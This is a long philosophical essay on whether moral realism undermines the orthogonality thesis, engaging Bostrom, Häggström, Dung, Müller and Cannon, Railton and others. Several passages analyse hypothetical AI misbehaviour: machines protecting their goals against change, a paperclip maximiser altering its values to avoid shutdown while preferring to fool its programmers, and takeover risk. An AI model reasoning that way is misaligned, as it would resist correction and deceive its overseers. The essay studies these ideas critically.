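Bentham's Bulldog is about 85% confident of moral realism, the argument's first premise. If he thinks the thesis can fail only through this argument, his figures imply about a 59% chance that the other three premises are all true, given realism (0.50 ÷ 0.85). If those three are equally likely, each has about an 84% chance of being true, given the ones before it.

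He then argues that if realism is false, nothing matters, so people lose nothing by betting that it is true. He gives this wager a 50% chance of being sound, which raises his figure from 85% to 92.5%. But the wager doesn't make realism any more likely. It is at most a reason for people to act as if realism were true, and if realism is false, a machine has no moral truths to discover.

His case for the second premise is better. A machine that took over the world would have to know calculus, and it would surely know that there can't be a married bachelor. The second is a modal fact, a fact about what is possible or necessary, and nobody learns such facts by observation. He argues that if a mind can work them out by thinking, it should be able to work out moral facts in the same way.

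In the discussion below the essay, a commenter compares moral assumptions to Euclid's assumption about parallel lines, which seemed the only possibility until mathematicians found consistent geometries without it. A machine might likewise start from unfamiliar moral assumptions and reason flawlessly to an unfamiliar morality. Even if only one of these moralities is true, as a realist will say, the machine needs a way to recognise the right starting assumptions as well as good reasoning. Physicists can measure space to find out which geometry describes it, but there is no obvious equivalent in ethics.

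Bentham's Bulldog thinks people have already managed something similar. Humans evolved to have children, but they also gained a general ability to reason, which they used to work out moral truths. Sceptics reply with evolutionary debunking arguments. Parents who cared for their children left more descendants whether or not caring was right, so our moral intuitions may not track the truth. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue that such arguments make it harder even to define the problem of aligning AI with the right values. The debunking arguments also weaken the comparison with humans, though a machine with a different history might escape our biases, provided it didn't learn its ethics from our books.

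A realist may be able to reach the second premise more directly. Hassan's *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* describes a popular argument that realism is false if some moral disagreements would persist among people who are rational, open to new evidence and fully informed about the non-moral facts. A realist who accepts this has to expect such people to agree eventually. She could reasonably expect the same of superintelligent machines, if they are rational in the relevant sense.

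A lack of consciousness is another possible obstacle. A machine that had never felt pain might not see what is bad about it. Bentham's Bulldog answers that a machine able to destroy the world would probably be conscious. If it weren't, it might try to become so, much as people might try an experience that many aliens had told them was the only good thing in life. This second reply assumes that the machine already wants what is good. Still, if there are moral truths and people can learn them, it would be rather surprising if something far more intelligent could not.

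Defenders of the thesis often say they can easily imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser. Bentham's Bulldog replies that they can just as easily imagine a mind that reasons perfectly about everything except evolution, which it rejects. Intelligent creationists exist, but few people would expect a superintelligence to be one. He is right that being able to imagine a machine is little evidence that anyone is likely to build it.

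The creationist example helps him less on the question of what is possible, because such a mind presumably could exist. He seems to accept this when he compares morality with chess. He says anything good at reasoning in general will be good at chess, unless somebody deliberately makes it bad at chess. If morality works the same way, somebody could deliberately make an amoral superintelligence.

His comparison is more of a threat to Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis, which holds that a paperclip maximiser needs no special defect. A creationist superintelligence's defect would show in its work, because it would keep misjudging how bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. To refute the strong form, a realist should be able to point to similar mistakes by a paperclip maximiser.

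### Häggström's "Tall Order"

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, considers a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to win games of Go. It could easily work out that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments, or that it would reduce the total amount of pleasure in the world. Häggström expects it to react with something like "Yes, but so what". For the moral truth to stop it, he thinks three things must hold together:

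- There is an objectively true morality.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows what it is must act in accordance with it.

He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and remarks on how kind the universe would be if it were true. The laws of nature would then both allow matter to become intelligent and guarantee that enough intelligence pushed the world towards the good.

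Häggström calls the second condition cognitivism, although philosophers usually use that word for the view that moral judgements are beliefs. He calls the third internalism, but it is much stronger than motivational internalism, the view that moral judgements bring at least some motivation. His third condition combines the third and fourth premises of the argument from moral knowledge. Someone could therefore be a realist and an internalist in the ordinary senses and still reject the Tall Order.

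Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order, but he acknowledges that it would weaken his own position if true. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a paperclip maximiser couldn't come to see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal, and switch. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier to do. In the 2021 paper, he concedes that this answer has "a bit of circularity to it", because it assumes that a machine can have a stable goal of making paperclips, which no superintelligent machine can have if the Tall Order is true.

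He is right to concede this. Saying that a machine which stopped for moral reasons wouldn't count as a paperclip maximiser only settles what to call it. The circularity is no evidence for the Tall Order either. Defenders of the thesis also have an argument from how agents can be built, which doesn't rely on the label. If a machine keeps its predictions separate from its goal, a true belief about right and wrong would be added to the predictions and leave the goal unchanged. A realist has to say that such a machine could never become superintelligent.

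Häggström concludes that the Tall Order lowers the risk from AI but, because it is uncertain, does not remove it. He considers the risk substantial, and puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next 100 years somewhere around 10%.

### An argument from tendencies

Other realists claim less than the Tall Order. *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, a LessWrong post, argues against Armstrong's claim that high intelligence constrains an agent's final goals very little. The post argues that intelligence tends to bring true beliefs, including true moral beliefs, and that believing something is wrong is a very good reason and motivator for not doing it, so superintelligent agents are likely to be moral. It concedes that this does not refute the weaker claim that a paperclip maximiser is possible.

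One commenter objected that each step describes only a tendency, and that several tendencies in a row don't make the conclusion "likely". Suppose, for illustration, that intelligence has a correlation of 0.7 with true moral belief, and true moral belief has a correlation of 0.7 with good goals, both strong correlations by the standards of psychology. If intelligence affects goals only through moral belief, its correlation with good goals is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If it also affects them in some other way, perhaps by making a machine better at stopping people from correcting its bad goals, the overall correlation could be zero.

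Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, cite growing evidence that the more capable AI systems now in use also agree better with human moral intuitions. They attribute this largely to developers' efforts to train systems to behave well. A capable model that hasn't had this training, or has had its effects removed, doesn't show the same agreement. If they are right, the correlation is evidence about the effects of training rather than intelligence, and it gives the realist less support than it first seems to.

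### Dung's reply to the internalist

In his 2024 article, Dung grants, for the sake of argument, that there are moral truths, that a superintelligence would know them, and that internalism holds with no exceptions for illness or irrationality. He then imagines a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and, without hesitating, turns everybody into paperclips. Internalism doesn't rule this out. It implies only that the machine wasn't making a sincere moral judgement, which Dung says "is not comforting."

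Internalists say the same about the amoralist. But Dung's reply means that the argument fails at the second premise instead of the third. If the machine has made no genuine moral judgement, then in the internalist's sense it hasn't learned the moral truth, even if it writes good papers on ethics. To repair the argument, the realist has to show that great intelligence brings genuine moral judgements, including the motivation, and she might try this in at least two ways.

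A realist might say that grasping a moral truth causes the motivation. Dung describes internalism as a claim about when we may say someone has made a moral judgement, not about what such judgements cause. That fits many internalists but perhaps not all. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) describes the link between judgement and motivation as "conceptual or metaphysical", and a metaphysical link would concern the judgement itself, not just what we call it. A realist who says that the judgement produces the motivation is making a prediction, which Dung can't answer by pointing out how people use words.

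Dung also objects that the internalist argument assumes that abilities cause goals, when it needed to show that some abilities require particular goals. This seems too strict. If learning the moral truth always produced a desire to act on it, no agent could have the knowledge without the desire, even though the knowledge came first. So a machine that knew the moral truth could not want only paperclips.

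So Dung's reply fails against a realist who claims a causal link. But causes can usually be blocked, as enough sun cream stops sunlight from burning skin. An engineer who understood how moral beliefs produce motives could presumably build a machine in which they didn't. The realist would have to say that this effect, unlike sunburn, happens in every possible mind whatever anyone does to prevent it. That is close to the built-in "to-be-pursuedness" that Mackie found too strange to believe in.

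Her other option is to say that genuine moral understanding is necessary for abilities that a superintelligence must have, a connection that the philosopher Peter Railton has explored. Dung assumes that whatever stops the machine from making genuine moral judgements has nothing to do with its intelligence. But if a machine that couldn't make them was also bad at understanding people, it would be worse at outwitting them, and it would matter a great deal whether its judgements were sincere. Dung's reply therefore works only if the motivating part of a moral judgement adds nothing to what the machine can do. That is plausible, because to predict people a machine needs only to know what they think is right, but internalism doesn't guarantee it.

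### Petersen's machine that has to work out its goal

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that a capable machine would need ethics. He begins by pointing out that the instruction to maximise paperclips is vague. Do staples count? Does a paperclip count if it is 20 nanometres long, or if it can never hold paper because all the paper has been turned into paperclips? Nobody could answer every such question in advance, so the machine will have to work out what its final goal is.

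It can't do this by checking each answer against some deeper goal, since that deeper goal would then be its final one. Petersen suggests that it would look for the set of beliefs and aims that fits together best. Its present plans would have to fit those of its future selves. But people can copy and alter software, so there would be no sharp line between the machine's future self, a copy and a descendant. By the same reasoning, it would see its designers as its predecessors and treat their goals as relevant to its own. It would also find no sharp line between its designers' goals and everyone else's. Petersen thinks that forming one's goals by making everyone's goals cohere plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

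The first half of this argument is persuasive. A machine that considered what paperclips are for might well conclude that it should make useful ones. But blurred boundaries between agents don't give them a common purpose. A machine cooperates with its copies because they share its goals, and Petersen himself adopts Bostrom's idea of tracing such agents by their shared values. By that test, a woman who wants to go on living has very little in common with a machine that would use the atoms in her body for its own goals.

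Petersen answers that while the machine is still learning its goal, there is no settled fact about whose goals it shares. But goals can differ greatly before they are settled. For example, two friends who haven't chosen a holiday may already know that one wants mountains and the other wants a beach.

Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. He admits that his argument wouldn't apply to a goal simple enough to specify exactly, such as making as many objects as possible of a given alloy, shape and size. If such a goal is enough to produce a superintelligence, he says, we would still be in serious trouble.

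### Whether the moral motive would win

Even a machine with a moral motive might not act on it. *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* gives two versions of the claim that moral beliefs motivate. On the stronger version, an ideally rational agent that judges something wrong has a decisive reason not to aim at it. On the weaker version, a sufficiently rational agent has some motivation not to do it, which other motives could outweigh. According to the post itself, the weaker version doesn't guarantee good behaviour even from perfectly rational agents.

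Bentham's Bulldog replies to Bostrom's suggestion that a strong enough desire could override anything. He first points out that developers can't write desires into a machine. They train it and see what develops, and if they ever learned to write desires in, they could choose good ones. This makes a deliberately built paperclip maximiser less likely. But training could produce a strange desire by accident, and there is no reason why that desire should be weak.

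He also denies that the desire would survive. He says that once a machine obsessed with paperclips had experienced pleasure, it would realise that pleasure was more worth bringing about, just as people can overcome their disgust at harmless things by thinking about them. But many people never overcome it, and a Humean will say that those who do succeed because they also care about being fair, so one desire has outweighed another.

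The essay makes its best point about the fourth premise when discussing intelligent psychopaths. People often fail to do what they think they have most reason to do, but Bentham's Bulldog expects that fully rational machines wouldn't. He thinks such a machine would avoid turning people into paperclips for the same reason it would avoid smoking. If a machine concluded that it had most reason to spare people, and always did what it judged it had most reason to do, it would spare them however much it wanted paperclips.

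But a machine that always chooses the option with the most paperclips has no weakness of will either. It never fails to act on its judgements about reasons, because those judgements don't control what it does. Bentham's Bulldog needs a machine whose judgements about reasons do control it, and the dispute is about whether every superintelligence would be like that. He agreed with a commenter that the power of moral truths to motivate was a further premise, beyond their being true.

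A moral motive strong enough to override an agent's other goals could also make the second premise less likely. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people in the future will aim at what is good, points out that if moral beliefs motivate by themselves, people may prefer not to acquire them. Perhaps this is why some people dislike lectures about giving to charity. A paperclip maximiser that suspected that learning ethics would turn it against making paperclips would have a strong reason to avoid the subject. Avoidance wouldn't protect the goal of a machine that came across the moral truth by accident, or that discovered the danger only after learning it.

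### When the moral truth does not favour people

Moral realists don't have to believe any of this. Bentham's Bulldog names the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick as a realist who could deny that reason alone would make us moral. Like an externalist, such a realist can accept the orthogonality thesis.

Even if the objection is correct and a superintelligence would do what is right, that might not be what people want. Häggström takes an example from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, the right act is whichever produces the most pleasure and the least pain. A superintelligence would then have strong moral reasons to turn as much matter as it could into "hedonium", Bostrom's word for matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains produce pleasure far less efficiently, so it would convert them too, killing everyone.

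Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the machine converts everything else, about a hundred billion galaxies, into hedonium. This depends on the Tall Order being false, even though the machine would seem to give up very little. If people can choose a superintelligence's values, they can tell it to leave them a galaxy. But a superintelligence that must do whatever is morally best would have to convert the Milky Way too if hedonistic utilitarianism is true, because sparing it would lose a galaxy's worth of pleasure.

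Dung says in a note that if human extinction is morally good, we probably ought not to resist it, and Bentham's Bulldog says the same. This is open to doubt, because on many moral views a woman may defend her own life even if the world would be slightly better without her. Whether or not we may resist, the possibility that extinction is good won't reassure people who hoped that a superintelligence would leave them alone.

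Even if a superintelligence would do what is right, the danger to people depends on how far the moral truth is from what they already believe. Forethought suspects that if realism is true, the correct view would strike most people as very weird, even alien. A realist can answer that we may be sure of some moral truths without knowing the rest, just as people knew that water puts out fires long before they had any chemistry. That seems fair if humanity would be replaced by paperclips. It is less convincing if humanity would be replaced by an enormous amount of happiness, because people's intuitions about that case conflict. A machine would spare us if it discovered a strict right not to be killed, but not if it discovered hedonistic utilitarianism, and we can't infer from realism alone which it would discover.

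## Whether a general intelligence would revise its own goals

The realist's argument assumes that there are moral truths a machine could discover. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, try to argue from a weaker assumption. They point out that people sometimes question and change their own goals, and ask why a machine that surpassed people intellectually would be unable to do the same.

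### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon reconstruct the usual argument that AI could cause human extinction as follows:

1. People may well build a superintelligence, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They accept both premises, but think each is true only in its own sense of "intelligence". People expect a superintelligence to escape control because they imagine general intelligence, something like a human mind but far better in almost every area. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to given ends. If "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

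A defender of the orthogonality thesis might answer that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, so what is true of instrumental intelligence is also true of general intelligence. Müller and Cannon reply that the thesis would then hold only for the instrumental part of a machine's intelligence, and the rest might still affect its goals.

"Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality: Can We Have It Both Ways?" tries to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second, the orthogonality thesis, implies that a machine with every human intellectual ability could have any goal at all. The paper doubts this, because someone raised to count grains of sand could think about it and decide to do something else.

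If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon doubt the first. A chess program can beat any human player without any information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to consider things outside the game and realise, for example, that more computing power would help it win more often. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They think a machine would need the general's kind of intelligence to threaten humanity, and they see no reason why a machine with that intelligence would not also question its final goal.

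The comparison gives weaker support than its proponents suggest to the claim that a general intelligence would question its own goals. A general who gives up a battle to win the war has changed her plan, but she hasn't asked whether the war is worth winning. She may be brilliant at redefining the problem without ever asking that question.

### The bribe and the promise

Müller and Cannon illustrate the difficulty with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary, hugely improved version of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. People who worry about such machines suppose that it could work out that it would win if it bribed its opponent, that it should therefore rob a bank to fund the bribe, and that it can't win if somebody turns it off. Yet they apparently suppose that it could never think that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon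 think it is arbitrary to suppose that the program could have the first kind of thought but not the second.

Häggström answers that "accessible", their word for the thoughts a machine can have, has two meanings. It can mean that the machine can consider whether a thought is true. In this sense, a superintelligence has access to every thought people have, including the one about promises. It can also mean that the machine can conclude that the thought is true. In this second sense, more intelligence can make a thought less accessible, such as the thought that the moon is made of green cheese.

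Häggström then argues that, for a machine that wants only to win at Go, "better" means "leads to more wins", so keeping a promise is no better when the number of wins is the same. This is unconvincing, because a machine that understood English would know that people don't use "better" that way. It is simpler to say, as Dung does, that the machine could know what it morally ought to do and not care. It would act on the thought about the bribe because bribery would help it win, and it would keep promises whenever a reputation for honesty helped it win, so its choices would not be arbitrary.

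Müller and Cannon allow that a machine might see what is right and lack the motivation to do it, but they say that this is an extra assumption that needs a defence, and that anyone who makes it no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. An internalist would certainly want a defence. But Müller and Cannon seem to be wrong that the assumption makes the thesis unnecessary, because the thesis is just that a machine could know what is right and pursue something else. They read the thesis as denying any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals, but Bostrom's wording is about which goals an agent can have and doesn't limit what the agent can think about them.

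They also consider the view that no goal is better than any other, which would leave nothing to reflect on. They object that nobody who makes the argument for existential risk has stated or defended this assumption. But the orthogonality thesis doesn't require the assumption, since an externalist can believe that some goals really are better and that a machine might not care which ones are.

### Häggström's four answers

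Müller and Cannon list four claims a defender of the thesis might make about a superintelligence and its goals. They reject all four because people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. Häggström addresses each claim in turn.

| What a defender might say | Häggström's answer |
|---|---|
| It could not reflect on its goals. | This contradicts the definition of superintelligence. |
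| It could reflect on them but would not. | It would often reflect on its instrumental goals. Nobody knows how often it would reflect on its final goal, and this may depend on how people design it. |
| It would reflect on them but never revise them. | This is nearly right. It would rarely or never revise its final goal, except in special situations involving other agents. |
| It would revise them but not act on the new ones. | This is impossible, because a machine's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. |

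Dung agrees that a superintelligence could probably reconsider its goal, but adds that it might have no motive to change it. Both replies therefore depend on an argument that a machine would normally want to keep its existing final goal.

### Judging a new goal by the old one

Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers whether it would be better to preserve ecosystems instead. On Häggström's account, it would judge both goals by the number of paperclips they would produce, because it hasn't changed its goal yet. If it expects to make a trillion paperclips by keeping its goal and a million by switching, it will keep its goal. Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro both expected most intelligent agents to protect their goals in this way, which is called goal preservation or goal integrity.

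In Yudkowsky's standard illustration, somebody offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he knows it would lead him to kill people, and he doesn't want people to die. Telling him that he would be perfectly content afterwards wouldn't change his mind.

The example is persuasive partly because Gandhi thinks killing is wrong, which gives him a reason to refuse the pill. A machine with no moral beliefs would lack that reason. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that without a reason like that, an agent that drops its goal makes no mistake about means and ends. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, but she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints all day, doesn't press the button, and wakes up with no interest in the wall. Southan and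 his colleagues conclude that she was never irrational, because she worked towards the goal for as long as she had it.

Their view fits one common account of what rationality requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* explains that, on this account, someone who has an end but doesn't intend the necessary means can become consistent by dropping the end. For example, a student who wants to be a doctor but refuses to study chemistry can give up medicine.

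Marian's case is different because she still wants a blue wall when she decides not to press the button. A critic in the discussion of *a timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a LessWrong post about the paper, objects that she makes her mistake at that moment, because keeping the goal is a necessary means to getting the wall painted and she knowingly fails to take it. This objection seems right if having a goal includes caring whether it is achieved later. Southan answers that an agent may pursue something for its own sake without caring about that, particularly if it has no feelings.

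Another commenter puts the disagreement in mathematical terms. Let s_t be the state of the world at time t, and let V_t be the agent's way of scoring it at that time. An agent that judges the whole future by its present goal V_0 tries to maximise the expected total of V_0(s_t), so it will normally protect that goal. An agent that judges each moment by whatever goal it will have then tries to maximise the expected total of V_t(s_t), so it will want to give itself a very easy goal, such as keeping everything as it is. Southan says he has neither agent in mind and isn't predicting what any machine will do.

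Even if Southan and his colleagues are right, their argument does not refute the orthogonality thesis. They claim only that rationality permits an agent to abandon its goal, and Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it. A rational superintelligence could therefore keep the goal of making paperclips. But their argument does weaken the case for expecting every superintelligence to keep its goal. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow argues against them, using decision theory, that even an agent with randomly chosen desires would have some bias towards preserving them.

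### When a machine gains by changing its goal

A machine that judges every change by its present goal will still change that goal if doing so advances it. Häggström imagines a more powerful machine capturing the paperclip maximiser and ordering it to care about ecosystems. The captor threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it can find if the maximiser refuses, and promises to build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, the size of Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise, if it obeys. The captor can read the maximiser's code, so the maximiser can't fake the change. Obeying would lead to more paperclips than refusing, so the maximiser rewrites its goal.

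*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the less dramatic example of an agent that makes itself always want to honour contracts, so that others will deal with it. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* collects many more cases, including these:

| Situation | How the machine changes what it wants | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| A partner won't help because the machine would have no reason to pay the promised reward afterwards. | It comes to hate breaking its word. | The partner helps. |
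| A rival may attack. | It comes to want revenge, even at great cost. | The rival leaves it alone. |
| It has to agree with somebody on how to split $100, or both get nothing. | It comes to find any share below $80 intolerable. | The other party settles for $20. |
| It expects to meet enemies who will want to hurt it. | It comes to hate green paperclips. | Its enemies make green paperclips, which count as paperclips by its old goal. |

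These changes work only if other agents can see, at least partly, what the machine now wants. They are also pointless for a machine so powerful that it needn't care how others treat it. The paper accepts that the orthogonality thesis fully holds for such a machine.

A series of such changes can end badly by the standard of the original goal. In one of the paper's examples, a paperclip maximiser allies itself with a thumbtack maximiser, and each comes to value both products equally in order to build trust. They then meet a third machine that values thumbtacks and wants to eliminate paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree, because by their new standard the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The first machine now wants to rid the universe of paperclips, although it had good reasons for each change.

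The exceptions could also help people. The paper opens with a story about a paperclip maximiser that expects its programmers to switch it off. Because they wouldn't believe a promise, it makes itself really care about them, and later about humanity. By the time it is strong enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to. The story is encouraging, but the machine would have preferred to fool its programmers, so the outcome depends on whether they can tell a real change from a fake one. The machine also changed to protect paperclips, not because it saw that people matter, and it would have adopted a crueller goal if that had made paperclips safer.

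### Whether goal preservation assumes that Hume was right

Müller and Cannon were thinking of a machine that comes to see that its goal isn't worth pursuing. Goal preservation rules this out only if the machine has no way to judge a new goal except by what it already wants. That condition is very close to Sinhababu's claim that people can reason their way to a new desire only from an old one. Nagel denied this, since he thought recognising the reality of other people could give someone a reason to help them regardless of what she wanted. Korsgaard, who thinks reason sets standards for ends, also denies it.

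For these philosophers, a machine that asks which goal is better may be asking which is more worth pursuing, rather than which leads to more paperclips, and the answer might motivate it. Anyone who says that no superintelligence could be argued out of its goal, because it would judge every alternative by that goal, is assuming that these philosophers are wrong. Dung states the assumption openly. He writes that defenders of the thesis reason that something can motivate a superintelligence only if it contributes to the superintelligence's existing goals, and he defends the thesis on the condition that this is true.

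The argument doesn't need Hume if defenders use it only to show what is possible. Suppose engineers build a machine that scores every option, including rewriting its own goal, by the number of paperclips it expects. The machine will normally keep its goal because it scores options this way, even if reason alone could move human beings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* describes value-based theories, on which it presumably isn't true that a madman ought to intend what serves his mad end. So perhaps the machine ought not to protect its goal, though it will still do so.

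To refute the thesis, Müller and Cannon would have to show that no machine of this kind could plan well enough to be a superintelligence. They concede that AIXI, the ideal agent in Armstrong's argument, can't revise its rewards. Yet AIXI can plan in any environment that a computer program could produce, which is about as wide a frame as possible. They could correctly reply that AIXI can't exist and that real machines would have to achieve their breadth in some other way, but they don't explain why this would require being moved by doubts about a final goal.

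The goal-preservation argument also applies only to changes the machine chooses. A machine's goal might drift during further training without the machine comparing the old goal with the new one, and the new goal could be better or worse. Müller and Cannon quote the philosopher Olav Vassend, who finds it puzzling that decision theorists neglect the possibility of updating what an agent wants, since nothing in the formal theory prevents it.

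### People who change their ends

Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that people revise their goals. For example, a woman enters a convent at 20 to serve God, loses her faith at 40, and becomes a nurse. She seems to have given up a goal she had pursued for its own sake, and she didn't choose nursing by asking how well it would serve God.

Dung offers two replies. The first is that we might think of human final goals as basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. This preserves the similarity between people and machines. But if these drives were our only final goals, the nun's devotion and a father's love for his daughter would both be means to survival or something like it, which is hard to believe.

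His second reply is that people and machines may differ. Intelligence and reasoning may help shape people's final goals, but in many current AI systems, he argues, developers set the goal separately through their choice of reward. This reply is better than his first, though it is only as strong as his argument that the reward determines a trained system's goals.

Häggström suggests that people change their goals because they are confused. They have no clear view of what their final goals are, if they have any, so they try one way of life after another until something feels right. They are also easily influenced by other people. On this view, the nun may have wanted to help people all along and only gradually found out. A paperclip maximiser would know exactly what it wanted, so it would have nothing to find out. The nearest human equivalent Häggström can think of is a drug addict who robs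 his mother to pay for heroin. The comparison is imperfect because many addicts wish they could be rid of the craving.

It's difficult to say whether the nun changed her final goal or discovered it, since she might describe her own life either way. But if defenders of the thesis insist that any goal a person gives up was never final, we learn nothing about people from their claim that final goals don't change. They would do better to admit that people sometimes revise their final goals, which shows that a general intelligence can do so but not that every one must. Some very clever people stay devoted to one odd project until they die.

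People do not always change for the better when they reflect on their goals. Reading, arguing and reflecting on his goals may lead a gentle student to join a murderous political movement. Müller and Cannon therefore need a reason to think that reflection would lead a machine towards decency.

Armstrong suggested to Häggström picturing the machine's goal as a point that moves through the space of possible goals as the machine revises it, and asking where it could stop. It could stop almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, but at only one point if every superintelligence must adopt the one true morality. There might also be an intermediate number of stopping points, in which case designers would have some choice and would need to start the machine near a good one. Human history gives little sign that there is only one stopping point for people, though a moral realist can answer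 that people haven't finished reflecting.

### Railton's hypothesis about learning

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggests that an intelligent machine might tend towards decency because learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations may have a common root. If they do, engineers could not easily remove a machine's ethical responsiveness without seriously damaging its general ability to solve problems. This is a hypothesis about how minds develop. Railton is an externalist and doesn't claim that moral knowledge necessarily motivates.

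Much of his evidence comes from young children. A baby has to trust her senses before she can find out how reliable they are, and has to trust other people before she can learn whom to trust. She also has to work out what the people around her want, because nothing else affects her as much. By their second year, children spontaneously try to help a stranger who is failing at a task, without being promised a reward. At three or four, they resist a rule from someone in authority if they think it is harmful or unfair. Children who are better at understanding other minds tend to get on better with their peers.

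Railton adds evidence from brain scans that people making ethical judgements rely heavily on the brain's default network, the same network they use to remember events, imagine possible futures and work out what others are thinking. One would expect this if moral thinking draws on general abilities rather than a special moral faculty. He also cites research in which psychopaths have trouble paying attention, controlling their impulses and foreseeing bad outcomes, including for themselves.

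People with manipulative, "Machiavellian" personalities are harder for Railton to explain, because they can be intelligent and successful. He answers that exploiting a community of people who share knowledge is different from building one. In trust games, where players gain by trusting each other but can also cheat, Machiavellians are more likely than others to follow the narrowly selfish strategy, but no known human community mostly plays that way.

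Dung replies that Railton's evidence is about abilities, while the orthogonality thesis is about goals. He adds that Railton's hypothesis is consistent with the thesis because it doesn't say that every possible superintelligence would be moral, although the hypothesis, if true, would weaken the argument that AI is dangerous.

This reply doesn't fully address Railton's argument. Railton uses "responsiveness" to mean reacting appropriately to ethical considerations as well as noticing them, and he imagines machines that give weight to other people's goals for their own sake. A toddler who helps a stranger has a motive as well as a skill. If learning about the world usually produced such motives, most superintelligent machines might have them.

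The main difficulty is whether machines would have to learn as children do. A baby depends on adults for years, so it benefits from trust and cooperation. A machine might learn about people from recordings, without needing anyone's goodwill. It could also work with copies of itself that shared its goal, forming a community of inquirers with no concern for outsiders. Even a machine that could only exploit human society, as a Machiavellian does, would be dangerous.

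Railton ends by suggesting that people are more valuable to a machine as partners than as "peons or fodder", and that a superintelligence should be able to see this. But a paperclip maximiser could agree with this and cooperate with people as long as they were useful, without caring about them.

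## Whether alignment writers answered the existing arguments

Railton published his objection in 2020, and Müller and Cannon published theirs in 2021. By then people had been writing about paperclip maximisers for almost 20 years. Philosophers had been arguing about Hume's view of reason for much longer. Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* appeared in 1970, McDowell's papers on virtue at the end of that decade, and Korsgaard's reply to the Humeans in 1986. Anyone who claimed in the 2000s that a highly intelligent mind could want anything at all was making a claim these philosophers had already given reasons to doubt.

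A writer who rejects a well-known position should do more than restate one side. They should tell readers that some people hold the position, explain why, and say what is wrong with their reasons. They don't have to refute Korsgaard before writing about AI.

### Paperclips, monsters and horses

When Bostrom introduced the paperclip maximiser in 2003, he wrote that such a machine "seems perfectly possible". He gave no argument for this in that passage and named nobody who would deny it. He expected a superintelligence to surpass humans in moral thinking, but wrote that its designers would have to specify its motives. He assumed that good moral thinking would not supply motives, and an internalist would want him to defend that assumption. He did call the paper a "cartoonish sketch", and it covered many other subjects in a few pages.

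Yudkowsky tried to explain why people expect machines to share their values. In a 2008 book chapter that Bostrom quotes, he describes old science fiction magazine covers on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist probably never asked whether a giant insect would find her attractive. He thought of her as simply attractive, and so assumed the alien would want her too.

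This may well be how many people come to think that a superintelligence would be kind, but it doesn't answer someone who has an argument for that view. A Kantian thinks that if the alien can reason about what to do, it has a reason not to kidnap anybody, even if it doesn't share human tastes.

Yudkowsky did argue, in a blog post from the same year called "No Universally Compelling Arguments", that because a mind is a physical system, whatever argument persuades one mind, it must be possible in principle to build another that responds differently. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the moral truth would persuade every possible mind. It is less effective against Korsgaard, who had claimed only that reasons must motivate people insofar as they are rational. She could agree that somebody might build a mind that ignored sound arguments, and call that mind irrational. Yudkowsky could answer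 that such a mind might kill everyone anyway, but then they would no longer be disagreeing about what is possible.

Fox and Shulman's *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (2010) went further and examined ways intelligence might lead to kindness. One is that agents benefit from cooperating. In *Benevolence* (2012), a LessWrong wiki article that cites the paper, Joshua Fox says that people often help others because they expect something back or want a good reputation. He thinks this would give a machine a reason to be kind only while humans were about as powerful as it was.

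Lincoln Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, reports that Fox used people's treatment of horses to illustrate the point in a talk. Cannon (not the Michael Cannon who later wrote with Müller) objected that the animal rights movement is growing. But animal rights campaigners are motivated by care for animals, not by fear of what horses might do to them, and Fox's question was whether a machine would care about people.

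Fox's wiki article also mentions a "moral shift (described by Immanuel Kant)", in which people come to value kindness for its own sake. For example, a man might start giving to charity to impress his neighbours and end up caring about the people he helps. Fox thinks a powerful machine is unlikely to go through such a shift, because it would protect its goals.

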